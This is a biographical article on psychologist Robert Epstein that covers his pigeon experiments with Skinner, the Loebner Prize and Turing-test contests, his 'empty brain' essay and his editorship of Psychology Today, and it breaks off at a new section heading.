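# Robert Epstein: a professional biography, from B. F. Skinner's laboratory to research on search engines

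## How did Epstein come to work with Skinner, and what did their research find?

Robert Epstein (born 1953) is an American psychologist who trained at Harvard with B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviorist of the twentieth century. He received his doctorate in 1981. He founded the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies and ran it until 1990. From 1990 to 1995 he directed the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for computer programs that converse in text, and from 1999 to 2003 he edited the magazine *Psychology Today*. Since 2012 he has studied online influence at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology (AIBRT), a California nonprofit he co-founded. These dates come from Epstein's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025).

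In his laboratory, Skinner studied operant conditioning, a form of learning in which the consequences of a behavior make it more or less frequent. A hungry pigeon that gets grain for pecking a key will peck it more often (reinforcement), and when the grain stops, the pecking dies away (extinction). A trainer can also teach the bird acts it would never produce unprompted by rewarding closer and closer approximations (shaping). Skinner's philosophy, radical behaviorism, holds that psychology should explain behavior by an organism's history and surroundings, without mental causes. By the late 1970s, most psychologists were instead explaining behavior through memory, knowledge and other inner processes. In *Behaviorism*, Staddon rates Skinner's experimental techniques as possibly the most important developments in psychological science in a century, but blames his philosophy and his impatience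 to improve society for the movement's decline.

### From Trinity College to Harvard

Epstein earned a psychology degree from Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1974. The main source for the next few years is his autobiographical essay, *Giving Psychology Away* (2006). In it, he says he was already an "ardent Skinnerian" who had collected everything Skinner ever published, including patents. In 1976 he entered a graduate program in community and clinical psychology at the University of Maryland Baltimore County. A. Charles Catania, one of Skinner's most prominent students, also taught him the experimental analysis of behavior there and had him work in his pigeon lab.

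That year Epstein wrote to Skinner and then visited him. He recalls telling Skinner what was on the walls and shelves of Skinner's own study, and finishing a sentence or two for him. Skinner asked him to do some editing on the autobiography he was writing, and then to work with him the following summer. By the end of the summer of 1977 Harvard had invited Epstein to become a full-time graduate student. (The essay gives Skinner's age at their meeting as 74. Skinner's birthday was in March 1904, so he was 72 or 73. Epstein was writing some thirty years later.)

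Epstein also says that he convinced Skinner to do research again, nearly two decades after Skinner had abandoned his pigeon laboratory. Epstein is the only source for the claim that he persuaded Skinner, but Skinner did return to research, and he co-authored papers on pigeons in *Science* in 1980 and 1981.

Online biographies tend to say that Epstein earned his doctorate without writing a dissertation, but they also list a thesis, *Columban Simulations of Complex Human Behavior* (1981). According to the essay, he had 21 publications in print or in press by the end of his four years at Harvard, and the department chair advised him to "staple some of your publications together and get out while you still can." The thesis title probably refers to that collection of publications.

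### Jack and Jill

The first of the *Science* papers was a reply to work on apes. In 1978 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and two colleagues had reported that two chimpanzees could exchange information about food through geometric symbols. Epstein (1981) writes in *On Pigeons and People* that the interpretation bothered the Harvard group because it credited the chimpanzees with intentions and knowledge when they had been extensively trained. He, Skinner and Robert Lanza, from the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, decided to make the point by getting the same result from pigeons.

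Epstein, Lanza and Skinner (1980), in *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*, put two birds, Jack and Jill, on either side of a clear partition, each with its own keyboard. Only Jill could see a colored light, red, green or yellow, which sat in a recess behind a curtain. An exchange went like this:

1. Jack pecked a key marked WHAT COLOR?
2. Jill put her head through the curtain, looked at the light, and pecked R, G or Y.
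3. Jack pecked a key marked THANK YOU, which gave Jill grain.
4. Jack pecked the matching color on his own keyboard, and if he was right he got grain too.

The experimenters had trained each bird alone for five weeks. In their first session together, the birds got more than half the trials right. Chance would have given 11 percent, since Jill had to choose the right one of three letters and Jack the right one of three colors. After five days living together in the chamber, they were right on more than 90 percent of trials. When the experimenters covered Jill's letter keys, Jack's accuracy fell to 30 percent over 135 trials, about what he would get by guessing among three colors, which showed that he had been getting the information from the letters.

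Most of the paper describes this in the language of the ape researchers, as a "sustained and natural conversation." In the last paragraph, the authors write that it "has not escaped our notice," a phrase made famous by James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on DNA, that reinforcement explains the exchange. Jack pecked WHAT COLOR? because that peck had reliably led to a lit letter, and when a letter was lit, further pecks had produced grain. They added that a similar account would cover the chimpanzees and human language. The experiment supports the claim about the pigeons but offers only an analogy for chimpanzees and people.

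In a follow-up, the experimenters taught each bird the other's job, removed the partition, and left one bird alone with both keyboards. Epstein reports that within about 20 minutes the bird was checking the hidden color, pecking the matching letter although nothing required it, walking across, glancing back at the lit letter, and then choosing the color. It seemed to be using the letter as a note to itself, which the experimenters had not trained it to do. When they took the curtain away, so that the bird had nothing to remember, it stopped pecking the letters, and it started again when they put the curtain back.

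By the fall of 1979 several experiments of this kind were planned or running, and Skinner named them the Columban Simulation Project, after *Columba*, the pigeon genus. The name also sounded a bit like "computer". In a Columban simulation, experimenters train pigeons in separate skills to see whether these yield behavior that people usually credit to higher thought. Epstein reasoned that if a pigeon with a given history behaves as a human would in a new situation, that history becomes a plausible explanation of the human behavior. If the pigeon fails, the experimenter learns nothing, because the guess about the history may be wrong or the pigeon may be too unlike a human. The method can therefore show that a certain history is enough to produce a behavior, but it is much weaker at showing that people or apes acquire the behavior the same way. Most of the later arguments concern this limitation.

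### Pigeons and the mirror test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup had reported in 1970 that chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors. He gave four chimpanzees 80 hours with a mirror, anesthetized them, and painted marks on their brows and ears where the animals could not see them directly. When they woke, they almost never touched the marks until he brought the mirror back. Each then touched them between 4 and 10 times in half an hour. Gallup concluded that chimpanzees have a self-concept. Monkeys failed the test, in one case after 2,400 hours with a mirror.

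Epstein, Lanza and Skinner answered in *Science* in 1981 with "'Self-awareness' in the pigeon." In *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons*, Epstein and Koerner (1986) report that the experimenters taught three pigeons two skills over ten days. Without a mirror, the birds learned to find and peck blue stick-on dots on their own bodies. Separately, they learned to use a mirror. While a bird faced the mirror, a dot flashed briefly on the wall, and the bird got food for turning and pecking the place where the dot had been. The birds had less than 15 hours with the mirror in all, and never with a dot on their bodies.

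For the test, each bird wore a dot on its breast and a white bib that hid the dot whenever it bent its head. None of the three pecked toward the dot during three minutes with the mirror covered. Within three minutes of seeing the mirror, they had done so a total of 29 times, according to independent observers who watched videotape. One bird, tested with a bib but no dot, made no such pecks. Epstein and Koerner point out that the rate was more than ten times that of Gallup's chimpanzees, but the comparison is weak because these birds had just spent days earning food by pecking dots.

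Gallup objected that an animal should start using the mirror to explore its own body before anyone marks it, and the pigeons had not done so. Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?* (2014) reports that the primatologist Frans de Waal called the study "one of the greatest travesties in behavioral science," and it compares the pigeons to a student who memorizes the answers to an exam. The comparison seems unfair, because no bird had ever earned food by using the mirror to find a dot on itself, and each had to combine two lessons to do it.

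The point about spontaneity is harder to answer. Epstein and Koerner reply that chimpanzees and children have also learned both skills, though without a teacher, and that "training" is a misleading word for the difference. They say that a chimpanzee or child who lacked one of the skills and passed anyway would count against them. But Gallup also wanted to know why chimpanzees pick up mirror use by themselves when monkeys do not, and the pigeon study does not explain that. Epstein suggested, only as a possibility, that macaques move faster and so have fewer chances to discover how a mirror works.

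For a long time it was also unclear whether the result could be replicated. Gelhard, Wohlman and Thompson tried in 1982 but had trouble with the training, and gave up on one of their two birds after nearly a year. Cheney got positive results with all four of his pigeons in 1984. Nautilus reports that several teams failed, and that some researchers suspected wishful thinking. Then Uchino and Watanabe (2014), in *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited*, repeated the procedure successfully with two birds. So the behavior is real, but few researchers take it as a sign of self-awareness. Wittek, Matsui and colleagues (2021), in *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons*, credit pigeons with noticing that an image moves in time with their own bodies, but not with understanding that the image is of themselves.

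### The box and the banana

The most cited of the simulations was based on a famous case of animal insight. In 1917 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described hanging a banana out of reach of six chimpanzees, with a wooden crate a few meters away. They jumped for it but couldn't reach it. One of them paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate, jumped from it and tore the banana down. Köhler thought that trial and error could not explain such a sudden, smooth solution, and that a concept like insight was needed.

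Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, guessed that the solution needs two earlier skills, pushing things toward targets and climbing on things to reach other things. Pigeons ordinarily do neither, so the experimenters could control which skills each bird had. In some sessions, a bird learned to push a small cardboard box toward a green spot that appeared at random places along the base of the wall. The bird earned nothing for pushing when there was no spot, and the banana was absent from these sessions. Learning to push took between one and eight weeks. In other sessions, the experimenters fixed the box to the floor under a toy banana, and the bird learned to climb up and peck the banana. They also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it.

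On the test day they hung the banana 41 cm above the floor near one edge of the chamber, put the box somewhere else, and left out the green spot. Each bird at first stretched toward the banana and looked back and forth between banana and box. Then, rather suddenly, it began pushing the box toward the banana, sighting the banana and correcting course. It stopped in the right place, climbed, and pecked.

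Eleven pigeons took part, and the ones with less training are the most informative part of the study.

| Training before the test | Birds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing toward a target, climbing and pecking, jumping and flying extinguished | 4 | All solved it, three in under two minutes and one after 24 minutes |
| The same, but with jumping and flying left alone | 1 | Flew and jumped at the banana for several minutes, then solved it at about 7 minutes |
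| Climbing and pecking, plus aimless pushing | 2 | Pushed the box all over the floor; one happened to stop in the right place after more than 14 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, no pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking the banana, no climbing | 2 | Stretched toward it and gave up, even with the box directly underneath |

The 24-minute bird worked under 1,000 watts of film lighting, and solved the problem in just under four minutes once the experimenters dimmed the lights. The groups were tiny, and the fast birds were not the first ones tested. Epstein's 1981 progress report gave the first three times as under one minute, about 10 minutes and 24 minutes. Still, the pattern across the table is hard to attribute to chance, because each missing skill produced a different kind of failure.

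### Generativity theory

Epstein built this into generativity theory, the idea that new behavior arises when previously learned behaviors compete and combine in an orderly way. At any moment several behaviors are possible, each with some probability, and what the animal has just done and seen keeps changing those probabilities. Epstein explained the banana test as follows, partly with colleagues and partly in later work.

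Through reinforcement, the bird has learned one set of habits for the banana and another for the box, and now both objects are in view. The habits compete, so the bird looks puzzled. It soon stops reaching for the banana, because it has already been through extinction for lunging at a banana it could not reach. It then turns to the box and starts pushing. Epstein came to emphasize the role of resurgence in this shift, meaning the return of older, once-rewarded behaviors when the current one is no longer rewarded. Epstein (1987), in *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires*, calls resurgence the main reason pigeons could solve a related problem, using a box as a tool to extend their reach. The last process is automatic chaining, in which the bird's own action creates the cue for its next one. Pushing brings the box under the banana, a sight that has always preceded climbing and pecking.

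It is uncertain why the birds pushed toward the banana, since they had been trained to push only toward a green spot. Epstein and colleagues acknowledged that this was "unclear and still under investigation." They did find that birds that had learned to push toward the spot but not to peck the banana didn't push toward the banana until they had learned to peck it. So the banana has to matter to the bird already, but this doesn't fully explain why the bird pushes toward it.

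The theory made two testable predictions, and both held. A pigeon that hasn't learned one of the skills should fail at the point where that skill is needed, and a pigeon whose jumping hasn't been extinguished should take longer to reach the solution. Epstein also reported that individual pigeons combined three separately trained behaviors (*The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires*, 1985), and later four.

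The evidence for the theory is weaker in people. Epstein (1985), in *Animal Cognition as the Praxist Views It*, wrote that the theory had proved useful in predicting intelligent performances in humans, and he worked with puzzles such as the two-string problem, in which a person has to tie together two hanging cords that are too far apart to reach at once. But he was assessing his own theory, and the outside tests described below used pigeons.

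### Insight, or a good imitation of it?

Epstein sometimes seemed to take conflicting positions on insight. In *Pigeons, Canaries and Problem Solving*, a reply in *Nature* to a researcher named Pastore about earlier experiments with canaries, Epstein (1984) insisted that his pigeons had met all the traditional criteria of insight. Yet his larger argument was that nobody needs the word. These positions are compatible if the criteria describe only how a solution looks. But then a cognitive psychologist can answer that the pigeons might have understood the problem after all, and the 1984 experiment could not rule that out.

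In *"Insight" in pigeons* (2013), Cook and Fowler tried to separate the two explanations. They first repeated the original test with two pigeons and different equipment. One solved the problem in 166 seconds. The other pushed the box around the arena for 20 minutes without solving it. When Cook and Fowler reread the 1984 paper, they saw that they had skipped the step of extinguishing pushing when no target is present. They added it, along with a short delay before each reward. After six more sessions, the second bird solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer to the banana. This is fairly good evidence for Epstein's view that the details of the training account for the birds' success.

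Next they offered a choice of two boxes, one with a flat top and one with a funnel and metal prongs on top that kept a bird from standing on it comfortably. The pigeons had earned the same rewards for pushing either box. A bird that understood what the box was for should have ignored the useless one. One pigeon pushed both boxes through two tests of about ten minutes and never reached the banana. Another reached it in all three of its tests, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds, but pushed both boxes along the way, often away from the banana. With only the flat box in the arena, the same bird needed 24 seconds. A later discrimination test showed that it could tell the boxes apart.

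Epstein looks largely right about pigeons, since competing habits explain the two-box result much better than understanding does. But the result rests on two birds, because a third hardly touched the boxes. Cook and Fowler also concede that they trained the birds to stand on a different box, and that practice on the flat one might have changed the outcome.

It is less clear whether Epstein was right about Köhler's chimpanzees. Cook and Fowler point to a growing number of crow and parrot species that seem to solve physical problems by understanding cause and effect. If so, two animals could push a box under a banana in much the same way for different reasons, and the pigeon's training history would do little to explain the ape's behavior. They propose giving these birds the two-box test. They also say an experiment is still needed to find out why a pigeon aims the box at the banana at all,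 a question Epstein had left open in 1984.

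## What did he do at the Cambridge Center, and what has he said about thinking machines?

Epstein founded the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in 1981. *An Introduction to The Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies*, from the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), a professional society, describes it as a nonprofit near Harvard where behavioral scientists could meet and share ideas. Daniels and Chase, in *Behavioral Studies*, describe its effort to bring the benefits of behavior analysis "to the culture at large" through conferences, publications, bookstores and accreditation.

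Epstein was executive director of the Center until 1990 and has been director emeritus since. The job involved a good deal of publishing, and he lists himself as business director of the journal *Behaviorism* from 1985 and then of its successor, *Behavior and Philosophy*, which the Center published. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) described the Center as obscure and as doing little besides running a chatbot contest, but ABAI now counts 182 continuing-education courses.

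During these years he also tried to rename his field. In a 1984 article, "The Case for Praxics," he argued that behaviorism is a philosophy and that the scientific study of behavior should break away from it under the name "praxics." A researcher could then study what pigeons do without adopting Skinner's views about mental causes. Epstein co-founded a Praxics Society the same year, and he still called himself a "praxist" in the title of his 1985 essay on animal cognition. The name never caught on, and most people in the field still call it behavior analysis.

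### How the Loebner Prize began

The Center's best-known project, which had little to do with conditioning, was based on a test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge converses by text with a hidden person and a hidden computer. Turing thought that if the judge could not tell them apart after a long conversation, we would have to say that the computer was in some sense thinking. He predicted that by 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The test suits a behaviorist institution because it measures only a machine's behavior.

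Hugh Loebner, a sociologist who ran his family's manufacturing business, wanted to turn the test into an annual contest. He and Epstein were old friends, and Salon reports that Epstein had once worked under him at the University of Maryland Baltimore County. Epstein recalls that Loebner described the idea to him on a Manhattan street in 1985, and that he pressed Loebner for details and eventually for money. Loebner pledged $100,000 for the first program to pass it.

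In *Why a Loebner Prize*, Loebner traces the idea to the early 1980s, when he was planning his own conversational program and realized that, even if it worked, he would have nowhere to prove it. He required that the contest take place every year and that someone win a prize each time.

A committee began meeting in January 1990. Its members included the philosophers W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett, who later chaired it, and Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1960s program ELIZA imitated conversation by turning people's statements into questions. Epstein writes that none of them knew what they were getting into.

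### The 1991 contest

Epstein described the first contest in "The Quest for the Thinking Computer" (*AI Magazine*, vol. 13, no. 2, 1992). Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009) reprints the article with slight changes.

The committee rejected Turing's design of one person against one computer because each program would have needed an evenly matched human opponent. Instead, it planned for ten judges to move among ten terminals, knowing only that at least two were operated by people and at least two by computers. Each judge ranked the terminals from most to least human, then drew a line between those they thought were people and those they thought were computers. The program with the best median rank won that year's prize. To pass the test, a program had to equal or beat the median rank of one of the people. The line didn't affect the score, but it showed which programs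 had fooled which judges.

The committee expected any program to fail quickly in open conversation, so the judges had to keep to a single everyday topic at each terminal. The committee was still debating this rule the night before the contest. The judges were recruited through newspaper advertisements and had no expertise in computing.

The contest took place on November 8, 1991, at the Computer Museum in Boston, before an audience of 200. Equipment failures prevented two of the four planned human contestants from competing with the six programs. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who was one of the referees, writes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that a delay cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven. According to Epstein, the judges changed terminals about every 13 minutes. Both accounts could be right if there were gaps between conversations.

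| Topic | Who was answering | Rank | Judges who guessed wrong, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's clothing | Lisette Gozo, a person | 1 | 0 |
| Shakespeare's plays | Cynthia Clay, a person | 2 | 3 |
| Whimsical conversation | Joseph Weintraub's program | 3 | 5 |
| Romantic relationships | Peter and Kenneth Colby's program | 4 | 2 |
| Second-grade school topics | A program | 5 or lower | 1 |
| Burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk | Three programs | 5 or lower | 0 |

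No program passed, but half the judges thought Weintraub's was a person, and he won $1,500. His program imitated human typing, with pauses and corrections. Clay's replies arrived all at once, and one judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

Otherwise the program's conversation was poor. At one point it sent a judge's long sentence back as a question, much as ELIZA would have done, and when the judge objected, it produced an apology and a joke about a lost electronic organizer. Epstein suspected it had won "for the wrong reasons," because nobody expects a jester to make sense. Audience members, who could talk to one another, did much better than the judges. Only five of the 77 who returned forms labeled the program human.

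### Shieber's objections

Shieber also thought the choice of topic had won the contest, and took this as a sign that the contest was badly designed. At the press conference, he asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but the rules prohibited "trickery or guile."

The restrictions also removed the basis for Turing's argument, which depends on a conversation that can cover any topic. And they didn't give the programs a clearly defined smaller task, because ordinary conversation doesn't stay within one topic. When a judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson," the referees had trouble deciding whether the question was about Shakespeare.

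Shieber's broader objection was that a prize helps only when the goal is just beyond current technology. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, set up in 1959, had a winner by 1977. Shieber asked readers to imagine an annual prize for human-powered flight in 1492. The first winner would have had springs on his shoes, and with only a year until the next contest, everyone else would have built bigger springs. After 25 years the organizers would have announced little progress, overlooking the work on anatomy and physics that would eventually matter. Shieber was alluding to a speech after the 1991 contest in which Epstein had said that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years."

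Loebner replied that a dependable annual prize gives people time to pursue long-term goals. He added that early research on springs might have been useful anyway, since it could have spared Mozart the sore backside he complained of getting from the mail coach to Vienna. He also said that nobody had formally staged the test before, and that this was reason enough to do it.

That last point is fair, but Shieber was right about the incentives. Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy, this time on the topic "men vs. women." Education Week (1994) reports that several judges that year mistook a program for a person. According to the *Biography* page of Epstein's website, no program outscored the humans in the contest's 29 years, and it ended in 2020 because of the pandemic. The contest contributed little to the methods that eventually let computers converse convincingly, which came from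 general research on machine learning.

Epstein directed the contest until 1995, by which time he had moved to California. He writes that the committee disbanded while planning the fifth contest because Loebner wanted rule changes that the members objected to. Salon reports instead that the members wanted changes along Shieber's lines and Loebner refused. The two accounts are compatible. Loebner (2001) confirmed in an email that the committee "resigned en masse." Salon also reports that Epstein and Loebner had stopped speaking to each other by then. In *Letters*, Loebner (2003) denied that he had micromanaged the contests and noted with satisfaction that the "horrible rule" restricting topics was gone.

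### From a Russian chatbot to language models

In 2007 Epstein published "From Russia, with Love: How I Got Fooled (and Somewhat Humiliated) by a Computer." He had spent months exchanging emails with someone called Ivana, whom he had found through an online dating service. Her emails were affectionate but rarely answered his questions. Eventually he sent her a line of random letters and received another long message about her life, with no mention of the nonsense. This was close to the test that Weintraub had suggested in 1991 and that Epstein's own contest had prohibited. It also fits Epstein's point about the jester, since people forgive a lot of odd replies from someone writing in a second language.

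In the introduction to *Parsing the Turing Test*, which he also wrote in 2007, Epstein said that computers far more intelligent than people would probably appear within 25 years. He thought programmers were unlikely to build them by discovering the rules of intelligence. He called machines that learn as humans do "very possible" and hardware that could scan and copy a human brain "inevitable." Learning machines came before brain-copying hardware, although language models learn from far more text than any person could read.

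The book's contributors included critics and supporters of the test, as well as Loebner. In his foreword, Dennett called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's idea. In another chapter, Eugene Demchenko and Vladimir Veselov discussed how to pass by exploiting the judges' limitations. Both men worked on Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing a third of its judges in five-minute chats that it was human. Epstein rejected the claim in a letter to *The Guardian*. His committee had set a higher standard in 1991, requiring a program to rank at least level with a person.

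Language models have since met a standard of that kind. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego went back to Turing's original arrangement. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, and then had to say which was the person. This time the judges could ask anything. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, judges chose it over the real person 73 percent of the time. They chose ELIZA 23 percent of the time. Without the persona instructions, they chose GPT-4.5 only 36 percent of the time, so a good persona still matters, as it did for Weintraub. GPT-4.5 is already well behind current models.

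Epstein had also proposed an "ultimate Turing Test," which a computer passes when it can successfully engage a skeptic in conversation about its own intelligence. He expected this to settle whether the computer thinks. People now often have such conversations with chatbots, and they still disagree on that question.

### "The empty brain"

In May 2016 Epstein published an essay in the online magazine *Aeon* that attacked the comparison from the other side. Epstein, in *The empty brain*, says that the human brain does not process information, retrieve knowledge or store memories. His argument goes roughly like this:

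1. Babies are born with senses, reflexes and the ability to learn. They are not born with data, rules, programs or any of the other things that make a computer work.
2. Computers really do process information. They store patterns of bits, copy them from place to place, and follow stored instructions.
3. People have always compared the mind to the technology of their day, including hydraulics, clockwork and the telegraph. The computer is only the latest comparison.
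4. The usual reasoning is invalid. Computers can behave intelligently, and computers process information, but it doesn't follow that everything intelligent processes information.
5. People don't behave as if they had stored copies of what they have seen. Epstein asked a student to draw a dollar bill from memory, and then to draw one with a bill in front of her. The first drawing was crude, although she had seen thousands of bills.
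6. Skilled action doesn't need calculation either. A baseball player doesn't work out the ball's path from its speed and angle. He keeps moving so that the ball stays in a constant visual relationship with its surroundings.
7. Experience therefore changes the brain without storing anything in it. The changes are different in every person and make sense only in that person's living brain, so nobody will ever download a mind into a computer.

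This is largely the position of Skinner, who held that experience changes an organism and objected to the idea that the organism keeps copies of the world inside it. Epstein says people learn by observing events, by experiencing one thing paired with another, and by being rewarded or punished. The last two are the classical and operant conditioning that behaviorists studied in the laboratory.

Some readers were delighted by the essay. Downes (2016), in *The empty brain*, begged anyone who theorizes about learning to read it. Joho the Blog's *The brain is not a computer and the world is not information* was partly sympathetic and blamed a general habit of treating everything as information.

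The main objection concerns what "information" means. Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) says that the concept is hard to define, but that genomes, immune systems and brains plausibly all process information, and none of these needs to work like a laptop. Epstein's second premise describes digital computers. Much of his essay shows only that brains are not digital computers, and few neuroscientists think they are.

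The dollar bill example has the same problem. The drawing is good evidence against a photographic copy in the student's head, but a partial record would also produce a crude drawing. She got some of the bill right, so something in her brain must have preserved those features. Most neuroscientists would call this a memory, though Epstein would call it a change in the brain. There is also direct evidence that particular cells matter to memory. In 2012, researchers in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT used light to reactivate brain cells that had been active when mice were frightened, and the mice froze in a place where nothing bad had happened to them.

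Baseball is Epstein's best example, because experiments support the idea that fielders use a visual shortcut. In 1995 Michael McBeath and colleagues found that fielders run so as to keep the ball's apparent path straight. This counts against a detailed mental simulation of the ball's flight. But fielders still have to detect when the path starts to curve and adjust their running to correct it. This is a simple feedback rule of the kind engineers build into machines, so the example replaces a complicated computation with an easier one.

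The fourth premise is logically correct. But cognitive scientists mostly defend the idea of information processing by pointing to what it explains, so refuting the bad syllogism doesn't refute their argument.

The essay is also hard to reconcile with Epstein's earlier writing. In *Parsing the Turing Test*, he said that people are "sentient computers, after all," and that machines would inevitably scan and emulate the brain. By 2016 he was saying that people are not computers and that the brain's contents cannot be copied. His later view is consistent with machines becoming intelligent in a different way from people, but not with his prediction that they would copy brains.

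### The brain as a transducer

"The empty brain" is mostly about what the brain doesn't do. In *Discover* magazine in 2021, Epstein suggested that the whole brain might be a transducer, which converts a signal from one form to another, as a microphone turns sound into electric current. It is ordinary biology that the eyes and ears are transducers, but Epstein suggested that the brain might connect people in both directions to some other realm, perhaps another universe. He thought this might help explain dreams, near-death experiences, and the sudden clarity that some people with dementia show shortly before they die.

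The theory is a strange turn for someone trained by Skinner, since it puts some causes of behavior in a place nobody has observed. The NESS (2026), the website of the New England Skeptical Society, gives the standard objection to separating mind and brain this way, which is that the mind is what the brain does and particular networks of neurons correspond to particular functions. A defender can reply that the effects of brain damage don't settle the question, because breaking a part in a radio also changes the music.

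To test the theory, someone would have to detect the signal or find a prediction that doesn't also follow from ordinary neuroscience. Epstein calls the theory "empirically testable," but no published experiment appears to have tested it. His 2025 CV lists a talk on it as submitted and a book as in preparation.

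## What did he do as editor of Psychology Today and as a popular author?

After leaving the Cambridge Center in 1990, Epstein started writing for national magazines such as *Reader's Digest* and recording short radio pieces about behavior. He had made some useful media contacts through the Loebner Prize. He also spent several years trying unsuccessfully to get a daily television show about psychology made in Hollywood.

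By then he was working in San Diego. Epstein's CV lists a visiting lectureship at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) in 1991 and a year as chair of psychology at National University, starting in 1993. Most of his later posts were research, visiting or adjunct positions, which probably left him more time to write. The main exception was a professorship at the University of the South Pacific, in Fiji, from 2013 to 2015.

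Most of his popular books came out between 1995 and 2001. The largest group are books of workplace games for McGraw-Hill, meant to build creativity, motivation or resistance to stress. The creativity games grew out of generativity theory, his account of how old behaviors combine into new ones. He also wrote self-help, including a fitness book with a star of the television show *American Gladiators* and a short story in which a young man learns from an older one modeled on Skinner. Another book, *Irrelativity*, is a spoof of modern physics. His more scholarly books from this period include a collection of his own essays.

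### Getting the job at *Psychology Today*

George Reynolds, who had earned his doctorate under Skinner, founded *Psychology Today* with two partners in 1967. They wanted a *Scientific American* for the behavioral sciences, and the magazine succeeded for a while. Time's *The Press* put its circulation at 1.1 million and its profit at more than $2 million a year under the editor T. George Harris. Later owners softened its content, and circulation fell. The American Psychological Association (APA) bought it in the early 1980s and sold it a few years later at a loss of about $16 million. Mervis's *Society Learns From Magazine Sale* called the episode "costly and divisive." A small New York company, Sussex Publishing, revived the magazine in 1991.

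Epstein's 2006 essay is the main source for what happened next. He published a short piece in the magazine in 1995, became a contributing editor in 1996, and kept flying to New York to get to know people there. In 1998 a salesman offered him a weekly radio show in Providence, Rhode Island, for $3,500. Jo Colman, the main shareholder of Sussex, paid most of the fee in the hope of selling subscriptions. Epstein thinks the show had about three real callers in three months, and Colman counted 12 new subscriptions, but by then the two men had got to know each other.

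In March 1999 Epstein heard that the editor-in-chief, a former *Time* journalist, was thinking of leaving because she couldn't pay writers properly. He called Colman and proposed himself for the job. When Colman laughed, Epstein made a financial case. He said psychologists were used to writing for nothing, and staff could rewrite their articles cheaply. He also argued that famous names would restore the magazine's reputation, and that professional organizations and classrooms would then buy it. He got the job in April.

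### What he changed, and why he lost the job

Epstein ran the magazine from San Diego and was the only psychologist on its staff. He describes the work as a set of conflicting rewards, as a student of Skinner would. The sales staff brought in most of the revenue, so advertisements were given as much space as necessary. The art director wanted large pictures, and the writers wanted every word printed. In theory, the editor-in-chief had the final say over the text, but there was too much for one person to control, and the publisher sometimes intervened.

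His biggest change was to have scientists and therapists write most of the feature articles. He also set up an advisory board of well-known psychologists, and the magazine began listing further reading after each feature. He says he was nearly fired over an article in which the psychiatrist Loren Mosher attacked the American Psychiatric Association's ties to drug companies. The covers were less scholarly. Epstein put Madonna on his first one because she was studying Jewish mysticism, and he admits that he sometimes struggled to find a legitimate reason to put a celebrity on the cover.

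Epstein reports that 83 credentialed clinicians and scientists wrote for the magazine in 2002, but only one did in 2004, after he had lost control of it. This is his best evidence that he made a difference, although the count is his own. He also says circulation held at about 350,000, which was respectable at a bad time for magazines but far below its 1970s figures.

There is little independent evidence about how good the magazine was under Epstein. Most of the outside comment he quotes is from his first year, when people were reacting to his plans. In January 2000, for example, *The Baltimore Sun* reported that scholars were optimistic, but the scholar in the passage he quotes, Gregory Kimble, was one of his advisers.

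The business plan failed. Students didn't buy the collection of classic articles he had edited for them, and the APA, wary after its past losses, would not distribute the magazine to its members. In March 2003 the publisher called to tell him he was being replaced by the 27-year-old news editor, Kaja Perina, who had a much lower salary and no background in the behavioral sciences. Epstein kept the honorary title of West Coast editor until 2006.

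He writes that the magazine then went back to pop psychology almost overnight. He had obvious reasons to resent the new management, but his account of his dismissal is fairly candid. He had promised to cut costs and bring in new money, and had managed only to cut costs.

### "Am I anti-gay?"

In its November/December 2002 issue, the magazine ran a small advertisement for *A Parent's Guide to Preventing Homosexuality*, by Joseph and Linda Nicolosi. Joseph Nicolosi was a leading promoter of conversion therapy, which tries to make gay people straight. An APA member who described herself as a lesbian activist called Epstein to object. He told her he had nothing to do with advertising sales and that readers could tell an advertisement from an article. Angry emails followed, many from people who said they were canceling their subscriptions.

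Epstein answered in the next issue with an editorial, "Am I anti-gay? You be the judge." By his account, it reviewed evidence that homosexuality is partly genetic and satisfied almost everyone. The surviving record of the protesters' side comes mainly from Epstein, so it is hard to tell whether they agreed. Nicolosi's critics thought his work was harmful. When Amazon removed Nicolosi's books, The New Civil Rights Movement (2019) described his work as a way for homophobic parents and psychologists to validate their feelings.

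Epstein's defense works for him personally, since he didn't choose the advertisement, but not for the magazine. The publisher chose to sell the space, and appearing in a magazine called *Psychology Today* makes a psychological claim look more respectable. When the APA owned the magazine, its supervisory committee reviewed advertising as well as articles.

The issue came back in 2015, long after Epstein had left. According to The Advocate's *HRC Asks* (2015), the Human Rights Campaign, a gay-rights group, found a therapist advertising conversion therapy on the magazine's website. The magazine first replied that it had no editorial control over such listings, according to ALA's GLBT Round Table, a group of librarians. It soon gave way and said it did not publish advertisements for the therapy.

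### The case against adolescence

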